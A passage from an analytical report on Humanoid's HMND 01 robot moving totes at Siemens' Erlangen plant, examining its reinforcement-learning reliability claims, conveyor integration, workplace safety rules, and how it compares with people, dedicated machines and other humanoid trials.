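In the handover test, the robot picked an item from a cluttered tote and gave it to a person. It practised only with water bottles, but throughput also rose by 40% for snack cans and 13% for small soft bags. Practice on one object helped with others, though less when they needed a different grasp.

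#### 1.5 times whose speed?

Humanoid writes that the ring-feeding robot worked at "1.5x the speed of the human demos", and promises "superhuman speed" in the title of its article. In those demos, people operated a robot by remote control. If the remote operator took twice as long as a worker using their hands, the robot would still be slower than the worker. Humanoid does not report how long a worker takes to do the same job.

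Even the factor of 1.5 describes only the playback rate, which rose from 60 to 90 targets a second, while the complete cycle became 1.4 times as fast. In The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026), Jarad Cannon, Humanoid's chief technology officer, describes robots "outperforming human demonstrations within days", which is accurate if taken literally.

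### From lifting one tote to emptying a stack

The tote test covered only part of the Erlangen task. In the test, the robot used both arms to lift a single tote from a table to chest height. At Erlangen, it had to take totes of two sizes from a stack that got lower with every lift, carry them to a conveyor and put them down. The test was probably harder in one respect, because the tote could face any direction.

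Humanoid's figure of 279 totes an hour covers only lifting, so it is not a more than fourfold improvement on the 60 an hour at Erlangen. At 12.8 seconds per lift, a robot can make 281 attempts an hour, and 98.9% of those is 278, almost exactly Humanoid's figure. That leaves no time to carry the tote or even put it back on the table. If the lift at Erlangen took 22.9 seconds and RL cut it to 12.8, a complete move would take about 50 seconds instead of 60, and throughput would rise to about 72 an hour.

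The robot also has to be reliable at every stage of a move. If it lifts a tote successfully 98.9% of the time, carries it without trouble 99.5% of the time and places it correctly 99% of the time, it completes 97.4% of moves and fails 12 or 13 times in 480 moves. Three equally reliable stages would each have to succeed about 99.97% of the time for the complete move to reach 99.9%.

The ring test is somewhat reassuring, because practising the hardest stage did not make the other stage worse. But none of the three tests covered the complete destacking task, and such a test would be needed to find out whether RL brings the same benefit there.

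### Will more practice reach 99.9%?

Humanoid says it has "line of sight" to its target. It bases this on a chart of one task, practised both in simulation and on a real robot. The two learning curves match as far as the real one goes, and the simulated one continues to 100%. The company concludes that reaching full reliability on real hardware requires only more robot time and computing power, not new methods.

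Four days of practice cut the tote failure rate from 22.4% to 1.1%, a factor of 20. At the same proportional pace, the robot would reach 0.1% in a little over three more days, so a 99.9% success rate can look close.

One reason to expect slower progress is that a robot learns less from each hour as it improves. Working without pauses, HMND 01 would fail about 35 times an hour at the start of the tote run and three times an hour at the end. At a 99.9% success rate, it would fail once every three and a half hours. A success that was already likely changes the policy very little, so useful examples become scarce just when the remaining problems are unusual.

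A simulator also contains only the failures its engineers have put into it. A cracked rim, a dirty camera or a worn gripper might cause one failure in 500 on a real robot and never occur in the simulation. Simulated and real success rates could therefore match closely up to 98% and then diverge. Humanoid found that changing conditions can shift the reward from 0.6 to 0.75, which suggests that much of the last percentage point may depend on things other than the policy.

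More robots would produce more failures to learn from. In *SOP* (2026), four robots practising together reached a 92.5% success rate in three hours, compared with 80.5% for one. This supports Humanoid's argument that robot time matters, but at a success rate well below 99.9%.

#### What other groups have found

Researchers elsewhere have also improved robots greatly with RL. Dong, Hung and colleagues later trained a robot arm on moving objects, such as a block on a rotating plate, with at most ten minutes of practice per task (*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, 2026). The table shows the results on real robots.

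| Source | Tasks | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Laundry, espresso, cardboard boxes | Lower on all tasks | 90% or more, except on varied laundry |
| Lei and colleagues | Eight, including pouring and folding | 68% | 1,000 of 1,000 trials |
| Dong and colleagues, *EXPO-FT* | Eight, including flipping a model egg | 68% | 240 of 240 trials |
| Dong and colleagues, moving objects | Four | 42% | 116 of 120 trials |

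The perfect scores are impressive, but they come from too few trials to establish a 99.9% success rate. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/*n*. *EXPO-FT* reports 30 trials on each task, so the failure rate on each could be as high as 10%. Lei and colleagues ran 1,000 trials across all their tasks, so their overall failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, three times Humanoid's limit of 0.1%.

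Without further training, their robots' success rate also fell to about 90% on average when conditions changed, for example when the surface was different. However, a machine that made juice in a shopping centre served customers for about seven hours without a failure. The robots used smaller, specialised models instead of VLAs, and people judged most of the results during training.

Amin and colleagues' results give more reason for caution. When a robot practiced folding T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised its success rate above 90%, while the second mainly made it faster. In a separate test, the robot learned to avoid one mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down, and reached a 97% success rate. That took two rounds of 600 attempts on a single shirt that always started in the same position.

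They also found that PPO, the algorithm Humanoid uses, did clearly worse than their own. This is weak evidence against Humanoid's choice, because they applied PPO to data they had already collected, and it works best on fresh attempts by the current policy. Needing fresh attempts is also a drawback, as *RL Token* (2026) points out, because every attempt takes time and adds wear to the robot. The eight tasks in *EXPO-FT* needed an average of 19 minutes of robot data each, partly because the method reuses old attempts. Humanoid's runs took days, though on different tasks.

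More PPO does not always help. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) reports that the success rate in simulation rose from 71.0% after 20 rounds of training to 76.2% after 40, then fell to 74.2% after 60. In another of its simulated tests, the trained robot succeeded in 231 cases where the old policy had failed, but failed in 77 where the old policy had succeeded. Factory staff would notice the new failures even if the average success rate improved.

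Robots can evidently reach such rates on some factory jobs. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper, covers a six-day live broadcast of AgiBot's G2 robots inspecting electronics. They handled 17,625 items with a success rate of 99.99%, or about two failures. The report does not mention how AgiBot trained the robots, so the result is not evidence that RL can achieve this rate.

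A direct test of whether Humanoid's tote robot had reached 99.9% would be about 3,000 lifts in a row without a failure. At 279 lifts an hour, that would take about 11 hours, much less than the four days the robot spent practising.

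## How does such a robot fit in with a factory's machines and workers?

A robot that grasps every tote correctly can still delay a factory, for instance by delivering to a conveyor that is already full. In its June feature, Siemens wrote that humanoid robots can use existing tools and workstations "without the need for any modifications". That may be true of the floor and furniture, but in the same feature Siemens called a robot without deep integration "an isolated solution". To move totes as part of a plant's routine, the robot has to exchange at least five kinds of information with the machines around it.

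| Information | Sender | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Job order: which stack, which conveyor, how many totes | Production or warehouse software | Someone has to start each job by hand |
| Conveyor status: free, full, running or faulty | The conveyor's controller | The robot may put one tote on top of another |
| Positions of other vehicles | Fleet-management software | The robot and a vehicle can block each other in an aisle |
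| Completion reports | The robot | Stock records no longer match the totes on the floor |
| Faults | The robot or the conveyor | The other machine carries on, and nobody comes to help |

One robot with a person nearby can manage without most of this exchange, because the person can press the start button, check the conveyor and wheel in the next stack. The exchange becomes necessary when nobody is watching or when several machines share the floor. If a robot and a driverless transport vehicle enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends, their sensors should prevent a collision, but neither can get past. Fleet-management software avoids this by reserving the aisle for one of them at a time.

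### One tote, step by step

A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors in a fast, fixed cycle, normally runs the conveyor. Neither company has published the signals used at Erlangen, but a simple handover could work like this:

1. Nothing interrupts the light beam at the loading end of the conveyor, so the PLC sends "place free". The robot lifts the next tote.
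2. At the conveyor, the robot sends "request to place". The PLC stops the belt and replies with "permission".
3. The robot lowers the tote, which interrupts the beam. It then opens its gripper and pulls back its arms.
4. The robot sends "clear". The PLC cancels the permission, starts the belt and moves the tote to the pickup point.
5. The robot reports the delivery to the production software.

The "clear" signal is needed because the light beam can't show whether the robot has let go. If the belt started as soon as the tote interrupted the beam, it could drag the tote away while the gripper is still holding its rim.

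Suppose the conveyor holds five totes, and the worker who collects them takes a 15-minute break. At one tote a minute, the robot fills the empty conveyor in five minutes. The PLC then stops sending "place free", and the robot waits for ten minutes, preferably before picking up the sixth tote. It loses ten moves unless KinetIQ's fleet layer can give it another job in the meantime. A longer conveyor would reduce the loss but take up more floor space, which is scarce in an old plant.

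If the robot breaks down between "permission" and "clear", the belt stays still. A crash of the robot's computer is harder to detect, because its last message may remain in the PLC's memory and look current. The robot and the PLC therefore usually exchange a heartbeat, a number that changes several times a second. If it stops changing for, say, half a second, the PLC treats the robot as stopped and raises an alarm. The conveyor should stop too if the robot's arms are over the belt, but if the robot has stopped at the other end of the aisle, the conveyor can safely deliver the totes already on it.

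Much of this logic follows from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). A lost connection must not create a hazard, make a machine start unexpectedly or cause it to drop what it is holding. A gripper that opens when the power fails would therefore be a poor choice for totes. Where machines work together, a stop control must also be able to stop related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

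Before the robot resumes, its software also has to determine whether the tote is on the belt, in the gripper or on the floor. If the software relied on its last record, the robot might try to place a tote it no longer holds, or report the same delivery twice. A camera image and the conveyor's light beam together would usually show where the tote is, and a person could check when they don't.

### What Siemens sells and what the trial used

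Siemens sells technology for such connections through Xcelerator, its digital business platform. In April, it listed six parts of the platform that can help humanoid robots work with the rest of a plant: a digital twin, AI-enabled perception, integrated control with PLC-robot interfaces, fleet management, industrial communication networks and drives.

Before the robot arrives, engineers can use the digital twin to check whether a 220 cm machine fits under a cable tray, or how many totes the conveyor should hold. Ciupek (2026) reports in *Brehm* that Rainer Brehm, who has run Siemens' newly combined automation business since October 2026, considers digital twins even more important now that companies use AI agents. During operation, a PLC-robot interface translates "request to place" into a signal that the conveyor's program can read, and an industrial network delivers it within a predictable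 time. Drives control the conveyor's motors. Siemens doesn't explain what its AI-enabled perception would add to a robot with its own cameras and neural networks. It could add fixed cameras that monitor the stack and the aisle.

Siemens' fleet management software could conflict with the top layer of Humanoid's KinetIQ, which does a similar job. If Siemens' software reserves an aisle for a transport vehicle while Humanoid's sends a robot into the same aisle, one system has to take priority over the other. The companies have not published how they would divide the work between the two systems.

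These are descriptions of what the products can do. Siemens did not write that the robot used any of them at Erlangen, and Humanoid did not mention Xcelerator, PLCs or other vehicles in January. Nvidia's Deepu Talla came closest to claiming that it did when he spoke in the April announcement of "Siemens providing the industrial integration backbone", but he named no connections and may have meant the partnership as a whole.

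The Next Web went much further, reporting that Xcelerator handled the integration and let the robot coordinate in real time with production systems, other vehicles and workers. But the article most likely presented a description of Siemens' portfolio as a description of the trial, because it lists the components in the same order as Siemens' product list, with only the drives missing.

The task could have run with very little integration as long as a person was nearby. The robot may well have been linked to the conveyor's PLC, since a link would have been useful and fairly easy to install. But the published results include no test of integration, so Siemens' April promise of a "factory-grade model for deploying humanoids in any industrial setting" must rest on its experience with other machines.

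### A fence, a marked zone or shared space?

The companies have not disclosed whether the robot worked behind barriers, in a marked zone or in a space it shared with people. Their written accounts of the trial don't mention a fence, a safety scanner or how the robot responded when someone approached. The companies say only that workers took over the totes at the pickup point. The Next Web described the robot as working "alongside human operators", which could mean that they shared a workspace or that a fence separated them, with the conveyor running through it.

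The arrangement matters because the robot is heavy. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the 300 kg machine has a kinetic energy of ½ × 300 × 2² = 600 joules. Slowing to half a metre per second near people would cut this to 37.5 joules, a sixteenth as much, and shorten its stopping distance.

Many robots without fences use laser scanners for this. Volkswagen Group's *Dynamic safety zones for safe cooperation between people and robots* describes an industrial robot surrounded by green, yellow and red areas. The robot slows down when a worker steps into the yellow area and stops when the worker enters the red area. It starts moving again when the worker steps back. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring, and Fraunhofer IFF's *Technologies for Safe Robot Applications* cites ISO/TS 15066 as the guideline for it.

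The size of the zones depends on how fast people and the robot move. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second.

| Robot's speed towards the person | Time to stop | Distance the person covers | Distance the robot covers | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
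| 2 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.8 m | 1.2 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.35 s | 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.7 m |

Real zones have to be larger to allow for outstretched arms and measurement errors. The robot also extends past its base when it holds a tote.

Such zones can reduce throughput. If a worker collected each tote from right beside the robot and every visit stopped it for five seconds, a one-minute cycle would take 65 seconds, and the pace would fall from 60 moves an hour to about 55. A few metres of conveyor between the robot and the worker would prevent most of these stops. The undisclosed layout also matters because the reported 60 moves an hour are more impressive if people regularly walked through the robot's workspace than if a fence kept them out.

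Scanners can also miss part of a worker's body. One that monitors a flat field near the floor can detect legs, but not necessarily an arm reaching over the conveyor from the other side. Cameras and scanners that monitor a three-dimensional space could detect the arm, but the rules for them are less complete. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says the 2025 standard on safety distances clearly covers light curtains and flat scanners but leaves open some questions about where to position three-dimensional detection zones.

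The cameras that guide the HMND 01's hands may help it steer around people, but they are not enough to keep people safe, because a safety system has to work even when the software that moves the arms has failed. Manufacturers therefore usually give the safety system separate sensors and a simpler controller that can stop everything else.

### New rules from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The trial took place under the directive, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that machines reaching the EU market before that date must still comply with it. Humanoid is aiming for a fully certified robot in late 2027, so that product will have to meet the new regulation.

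It is unclear how Humanoid dealt with the legal requirements for its prototype. The Regulation exempts research machines intended for temporary use in laboratories, and the Directive has a similar exemption, but a working electronics factory probably would not count as a laboratory. Neither company has published a risk assessment or a declaration of conformity for the robot at Erlangen.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer has to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as of intended use. For machines whose behaviour can evolve and that work with varying levels of autonomy, the European Union adds several requirements:

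- The control system must not let the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a form they can understand, for example with a light that shows which way it is about to turn.

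The first requirement could limit Humanoid's main selling point. The company says it can train a policy for a new task within 24 hours, but a robot that has learned to lift totes may create different hazards when it handles sharp metal parts. Someone has to define the new task and assess its risks, which may take longer than the training.

The Regulation requires stricter approval procedures, involving an independent testing body, for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A network that detects people and triggers a stop could be covered, although it is unclear whether a network that no longer changes after training counts as "self-evolving". The network that lifts totes probably would not be covered, provided that a separate, conventional system keeps people safe. This gives Humanoid a strong incentive to keep its safety system simple.

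The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that only automates work does not have a safety function just because it is part of a machine.

Before the amendment, a manufacturer faced both the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and those of the Machinery Regulation. Now the European Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. In principle this spares manufacturers a second assessment, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The change also means Humanoid may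 have to certify its robot in 2027 without knowing the exact AI rules for the following year.

### Standards that don't quite fit

The law sets goals, such as preventing dangerous contact with moving parts, and technical standards give engineers ways to reach them. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standards, but a machine that follows one the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

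ISO 10218:2025, the revised international standard for industrial robots, is the obvious one to apply to the arms. One part covers the robot and the other covers its use in a particular workplace. The 2025 edition incorporates much of the earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a space, but it was written mainly for robots in a fixed position. ISO 3691-4 is the corresponding standard for the base. It covers driverless industrial trucks, which don't normally have two arms that reach over a conveyor.

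ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, the working draft for machines that combine the two, covers only the robot. A separate second part is planned on integrating such robots into a workplace. Much of the risk at Erlangen would depend on that integration, including the conveyor, the aisle and where people stand. The United States is further ahead. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a three-part standard for industrial mobile robots, ranging from the robot's design to the duties of the company using it.

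Work on a safety standard for robots that balance actively began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a component supplier that belongs to the working group. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 9 January 2026 as the start date for the European version. Here too, the first part covers only the robot.

### Why wheels are easier to certify

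The simplest way to make most machines safe is to stop them and cut the power. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine's control system to cut power to the motors concerned once the hazardous functions have stopped. This suits a robot on four wheels, which stays upright without power.

ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that balance actively and "could become unstable in the absence of power". A stop command to such a robot can create a hazard. Its motors, battery, balance sensors and control software have to keep working during an emergency, so the manufacturer has to show that each is reliable enough or has a backup.

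The law doesn't rule out legged robots, because it allows a stop that leaves the motors powered where there is an operational reason, as long as the control system monitors and maintains the stopped state. A robot could also crouch before it switches off. But both solutions require much more evidence than a brake. Unlike the wheeled version, Humanoid's two-legged robot keeps its balance with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. If an authority regarded balance as a safety function, that policy might also need the special approval procedure for machine learning.

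A tall robot can tip over even on wheels. Suppose its centre of gravity is 90 cm above the floor and 30 cm behind the front wheels. It will start to tip forwards if it brakes harder than 9.81 × 30/90, or about 3.3 metres per second squared. From full speed, it needs at least 61 cm to stop without tipping, however good its brakes are. A heavy tote held out in front lowers the braking limit further. Humanoid can reduce the robot's speed when it carries a load, which is far easier to test than a walking policy.

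### The people at the pickup point

The companies' accounts of the trial quote managers from Humanoid, Siemens and Nvidia, but not a works council, a trade union or anyone who collected the totes. Siemens' works council does not appear to have commented publicly on the trial.

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say in introducing technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A robot with cameras on all sides could plausibly do that, especially if it sends images to a server outside the plant. Siemens probably had to discuss the trial with employee representatives beforehand, but any agreement they reached would usually stay inside the company.

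When BMW presented humanoid robots at its Leipzig plant in June, Freie Presse's *Humanoide Roboter bei BMW in Leipzig vorgestellt* (2026) asked in its headline whether they would soon replace employees.

Siemens' April newsletter, *Industry Signals* (2026), offers more optimistic evidence on how people feel about robots. In a study by the RAI Institute, an American robotics research organisation, visitors to a shopping centre near Boston steered a four-legged robot through an arena. Afterwards they felt more comfortable with robots in several settings, including factories, and only 12% reported feeling nervous. But these visitors had chosen to try the robot, and they controlled it themselves for a few minutes. A worker at Erlangen would stand near a much heavier machine that moves by itself, and might wonder what it will be able to do next year.

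Even without job losses, the robot can change the work that remains. If it puts down a tote every minute and there is room for only one, the worker has to collect one every minute. The Machinery Regulation's ergonomic principles include avoiding "a machine-determined work rate" and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. These principles protect a machine's operators. It is debatable whether someone who only collects totes counts as an operator, but the case is stronger for someone who has to watch for failed grasps. A conveyor with room for several totes would help the collector, who could take five at once and then do something else. The person watching the robot would benefit more from a higher success rate.

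## How does the result compare with people, conventional machines and other robots?

The HMND 01 took a minute to move each tote at Erlangen. A person would almost certainly have been faster, and a machine built only to unstack totes would have been faster still. Humanoid and Siemens did not say in their announcements how fast people do the job, so the comparison has to start with an estimate.

Suppose a worker needs six seconds to grip a tote and put it down, walks at 1 metre per second while carrying it, and returns at 1.25 metres per second. The result depends heavily on the distance to the conveyor.

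| Distance to conveyor | Time per tote | Totes per hour | Time for 480 totes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 9.6 s | 375 | 1 h 17 min |
| 5 m | 15 s | 240 | 2 h |
| 15 m | 33 s | 109 | 4 h 24 min |
| 30 m | 60 s | 60 | 8 h |

The robot would keep up with this worker only if the conveyor were 30 metres away, which is unlikely for a workstation that Humanoid could copy on its own premises. Real workers take breaks and get tired, but they can also carry two empty totes at once. If the conveyor was a few metres away, a person is probably about four times as fast as the robot was.

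A slow robot can still be useful because the aim is to save workers' time. With the conveyor five metres away, a person needs two hours to move 480 totes. If the robot fails 48 times in a shift and each failure takes someone a minute to fix, workers spend 48 minutes to save two hours. If someone has to stand beside the robot all day, they spend eight hours to save two. The number and length of interventions therefore matter more in this comparison than the robot's speed, but the companies did not publish them.

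### Machines built for the job

A typical destacking machine is a frame over a conveyor. Clamps grip the second tote from the bottom of a stack and lift it with everything above it, and the conveyor carries the lowest tote away. The clamps then lower the rest of the stack and start again. At six seconds per tote, the machine would unstack eight totes in 48 seconds, while the HMND 01 would need eight minutes.

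The clamps move to a fixed height and need a rim there to grip. A different tote size may need a mechanical adjustment, and a cracked rim or a crooked stack can jam the machine. An industrial robot arm with a camera handles more variation, but it needs a suitable gripper and a permanent place within reach of both the stack and the conveyor. The paces in the table are estimates, except for the HMND 01's.

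| | Totes per hour | Floor space | Set-up | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, conveyor 5 m away | 240 | An aisle | A few minutes of instruction | Almost any, including damaged ones |
| HMND 01 | 60 | An aisle and somewhere to charge | Training on the task, safety assessment | Two sizes at Erlangen |
| Fixed arm with camera | 360 | A permanent cell, usually with a fence or scanners | Design, installation and programming | Several sizes, if the gripper fits them |
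| Destacking machine | 600 | A permanent place on the conveyor line | Mechanical installation, link to the conveyor | One or a few standard sizes in straight stacks |

The table excludes ordinary driverless vehicles because they can carry a whole stack across the factory but can't take it apart. They would need a person or one of the other machines to do that at the end of the route.

If one workstation needs 600 totes an hour, the destacking machine is the obvious choice, since the factory would otherwise need ten HMND 01s. But if five workstations need 12 totes an hour each, a machine at each one would run for only 72 seconds an hour. One mobile robot could in principle serve all five, although driving between them would take some of its time. A general-purpose robot makes most sense where the work is scattered and changes often, which fits Maximilian Metzner's description of the Erlangen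 plant.

The factory could also use driverless vehicles to bring the stacks to one central destacking machine. That might well outperform the robot too, if there is room for the machine and the extra traffic.

### What Humanoid's other trials add

Humanoid tested an early "pre-alpha" robot at Schaeffler's site in Erlangen and announced the result on 29 October 2025. The robot picked metal bearing rings out of cluttered bins, put them on a buffer table and moved between stations. The Next Web attributes this trial to the wheeled Alpha, the model that worked at Siemens, but Humanoid described the Alpha as the robot for the next phase. eWeek's *This Industrial Humanoid Robot Just Hit a Major Milestone This Month* describes the Alpha performing the ring task in public at Schaeffler's CES stand in January 2026.

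The Schaeffler trial used loose rings, which are harder to grip than the totes in the Siemens trial because they lie at all angles and partly cover one another. Humanoid published no pace or success rate for that trial, saying only that the results "fully met the established expectations".

The trial at Ford in Cologne is the closest match to the one at Siemens, because the same model of robot moved totes between workstations. The robot made 83 picks an hour at Ford, 38% more than at Siemens. Humanoid also reported that the project took six weeks, including development, and needed only one hour of data collection on the robot. The Siemens trial left open how quickly the robot can learn another job, and the Ford trial partly answers this. However, Humanoid had already trained the robot's AI model on large datasets, and the task was similar to the one at Siemens.

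At Ford the robot also drove to a shelf, found a thin sheet-metal car part, reached in and lifted it with both arms, and put it on a table. Humanoid gave no figures for this task, but Siemens rates reaching into a shelf one level harder than carrying boxes.

In January and February 2026 the robot moved boxes from a pallet to a trolley at the car-parts supplier Martur Fompak. SAP's warehouse software sent orders to the robot over the internet, and the robot needed no custom control system on site. Humanoid's *HMND 01 Alpha goes to work* (2026) calls this the first time that an outside company's business software had controlled one of its robots in live production. If so, Siemens' production software cannot have controlled the robot at Erlangen, where the trial had finished by mid-January. This is further evidence against press accounts of deep integration there, although the robot may still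 have had a simple link to the conveyor.

SAP lists "400 daily production line feeds" in its account of the Martur Fompak project. At 60 deliveries an hour, one robot would need six hours and 40 minutes to make that many. But the number may describe the plant's total demand or a planned system, so it can't be treated as a measured pace for the HMND 01.

*Humanoid partners with Bosch, Schaeffler to scale robot production* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that Humanoid completed another proof of concept in March with the German engineering group Bosch. Together, the trials show that Humanoid can repeatedly get a robot to do a prepared job at a customer's site. Only the Ford and Siemens trials have a published pace and success rate.

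### Longer runs in other companies' factories

The American company Figure has published a much longer record. Its two-legged Figure 02 robots worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, taking sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placing them on a fixture for conventional robots to weld. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, they ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded over 90,000 parts. Figure describes ten-hour shifts, so those hours equal about 125 shifts, or six months of weekdays, which means the robots did not run full shifts for the whole 11 months.

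The robots averaged about 72 parts an hour, little more than half the 129 that would be possible if each three-part cycle took the 84 seconds allowed. They may have been waiting for the next car rather than working too slowly, because 90,000 parts is three for each of the 30,000 cars they helped to build.

Assembly Magazine reports that Figure's goals were for more than 99% of cycles to succeed in each shift, with no human interventions. Figure's own account does not include the rates it achieved. Figure said the forearm, where the electronics and moving cables had little space, failed most often. Two weeks at Erlangen would have been too short to reveal much about that kind of wear.

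BMW considered the trial successful enough to continue with the next model, Figure 03. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes a new task, in which the robot takes unsorted parts out of large containers and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. In June, BMW showed journalists in Leipzig how it trains humanoid robots, which it planned to use from the summer, according to Freie Presse. By late July it was testing them in assembly, material flow and work on high-voltage batteries, according to Industriemagazin's *Humanoide Roboter*. The Leipzig programme covers more kinds of work than the Siemens trial did, but that range doesn't show how well the robots perform.

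Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has the longest record of moving totes. The logistics company GXO uses it in a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, to take totes from mobile robots and put them on a conveyor. An early report, Transport Topics' *GXO Logistics Testing Humanoid Robot at Georgia Facility*, called it "a little slow". By November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). The HMND 01 would have moved 4,800 at Siemens if it had kept up its reported pace for ten eight-hour days.

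Digit's total of 100,000 totes is better evidence of endurance than of speed. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics, GXO sign multi-year humanoid deployment agreement* (2024) shows that Digit had begun commercial work by June 2024. The total averages about 270 totes per weekday since then. One HMND 01 working at the Erlangen pace would move that many in under five hours, while GXO used "a small fleet" of Digits, according to Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics*. The Digits may have spent much of the day waiting for totes to arrive. Agility did not report how often people had to help them.

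### Sorting car parts at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a result for a harder job than moving totes. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's new model on 10 November. The model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik. The robot picked loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

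The brackets arrived loose in a bin, and the robot had to pick them in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the order while another moved the arms and hands. This resembles the work BMW has chosen for Figure 03. Metzner thought no commercial product had reached the level of difficulty of picking single parts out of a bin. The Mercedes test was a proof of concept, so it doesn't contradict his view, but it suggests that robots are quickly getting better at such work.

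Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved the model's performance, which then dropped only slightly on the real production line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). The small drop matters because robots often do worse when lighting and surroundings change. But Google DeepMind had not disclosed how long the test lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

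The table brings the main trials together. A dash means that the companies' accounts cited here give no figure.

| Trial and who reported it | Task | Duration | Pace | Success rate | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Erlangen (The Robot Report, Siemens) | Totes from stack to conveyor | 2 weeks on site | 60 totes an hour | Above 90% | None for over 30 minutes |
| Ford, Cologne (Humanoid) | Totes between workstations | 6 weeks, including development | 83 picks an hour | 97% | None for 1 hour |
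| Schaeffler, Erlangen (Humanoid) | Rings from bin to table | – | – | – | – |
| Martur Fompak (Humanoid) | Boxes from pallet to trolley | January–February 2026, including development | – | – | – |
| BMW, Spartanburg (Figure) | Sheet metal onto a welding fixture | 11 months, over 1,250 hours of operation | About 72 parts an hour, calculated | Only a target, above 99% | Only a target, none |
| GXO, Flowery Branch (Agility Robotics) | Totes from mobile robots to conveyor | About 17 months of commercial work | Over 100,000 totes in total | – | – |
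| Mercedes-Benz (Google DeepMind) | Brackets from bin to ordered containers | – | – | 96% | Described as autonomous |

### Why 96% isn't necessarily better than 90%

The choice of task alone can change success rates by much more than the gaps between Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens, so their order in the success column (Ford first, Siemens third) is not a reliable ranking. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the laboratory results for the model used at Mercedes-Benz. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%.

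An earlier version, with the same robot and hands, had an even wider spread of success rates. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It also picked things up from a table 68.4% of the time but from the floor only 45.7% of the time, so height could matter in destacking too.

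The trials also count success in different units. Figure counted a cycle as successful only if all three parts were in place. A robot that handles each part correctly 90% of the time would complete 73% of cycles, so "above 90%" at Siemens could become 73% under Figure's rule. The 96% at Mercedes-Benz could refer to single brackets, in which case a set of ten would be complete only 66% of the time, or to whole sets of ten, in which case the robot handled each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

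The success rate can also change depending on how human help is counted. In a May interview reposted by Hernández Dalas (2026), Artem Sokolov gave two targets for Humanoid's first robots in regular use: 95% autonomous success and 99% "with the fallback strategy". In 480 moves, the first would mean 24 failures and the second about five. Both figures would accurately describe the same robot, so a company could choose which to publish. Sokolov did not define the fallback, which might be a second attempt by the robot or help from a person.

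Pace is no easier to compare, because a tote, a ring and a sheet-metal panel take different amounts of work to move, and distances vary. Some robots also have to wait for a production line, while others can work at full speed. The table supports only a rough division by type of evidence. Figure and Agility have shown that their robots can work for months, but have not published how reliably the robots did so. Humanoid and Google DeepMind have published success rates from trials that were short or of unknown length.

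AgiBot's six-day broadcast, with a published success rate of 99.99%, is the strongest factory result of this kind discussed here. However, inspecting electronics at a prepared station is a different job from emptying a stack.

### Fraunhofer IPA's benchmark

Independent tests under fixed conditions would remove some of these problems. In May 2026, Fraunhofer IPA (2026) presented a benchmark for humanoid robots that manufacturers and users can commission in whole or in part. It covers six areas and uses established industrial standards where they exist. The institute first applied it to the version of the Unitree G1 delivered in May 2025. A dash in the table means the announcement gives no result.

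| Area | Examples of what it tests | Result for the G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies and basic capabilities | Sensors, grippers, walking speed, grip force, load | – |
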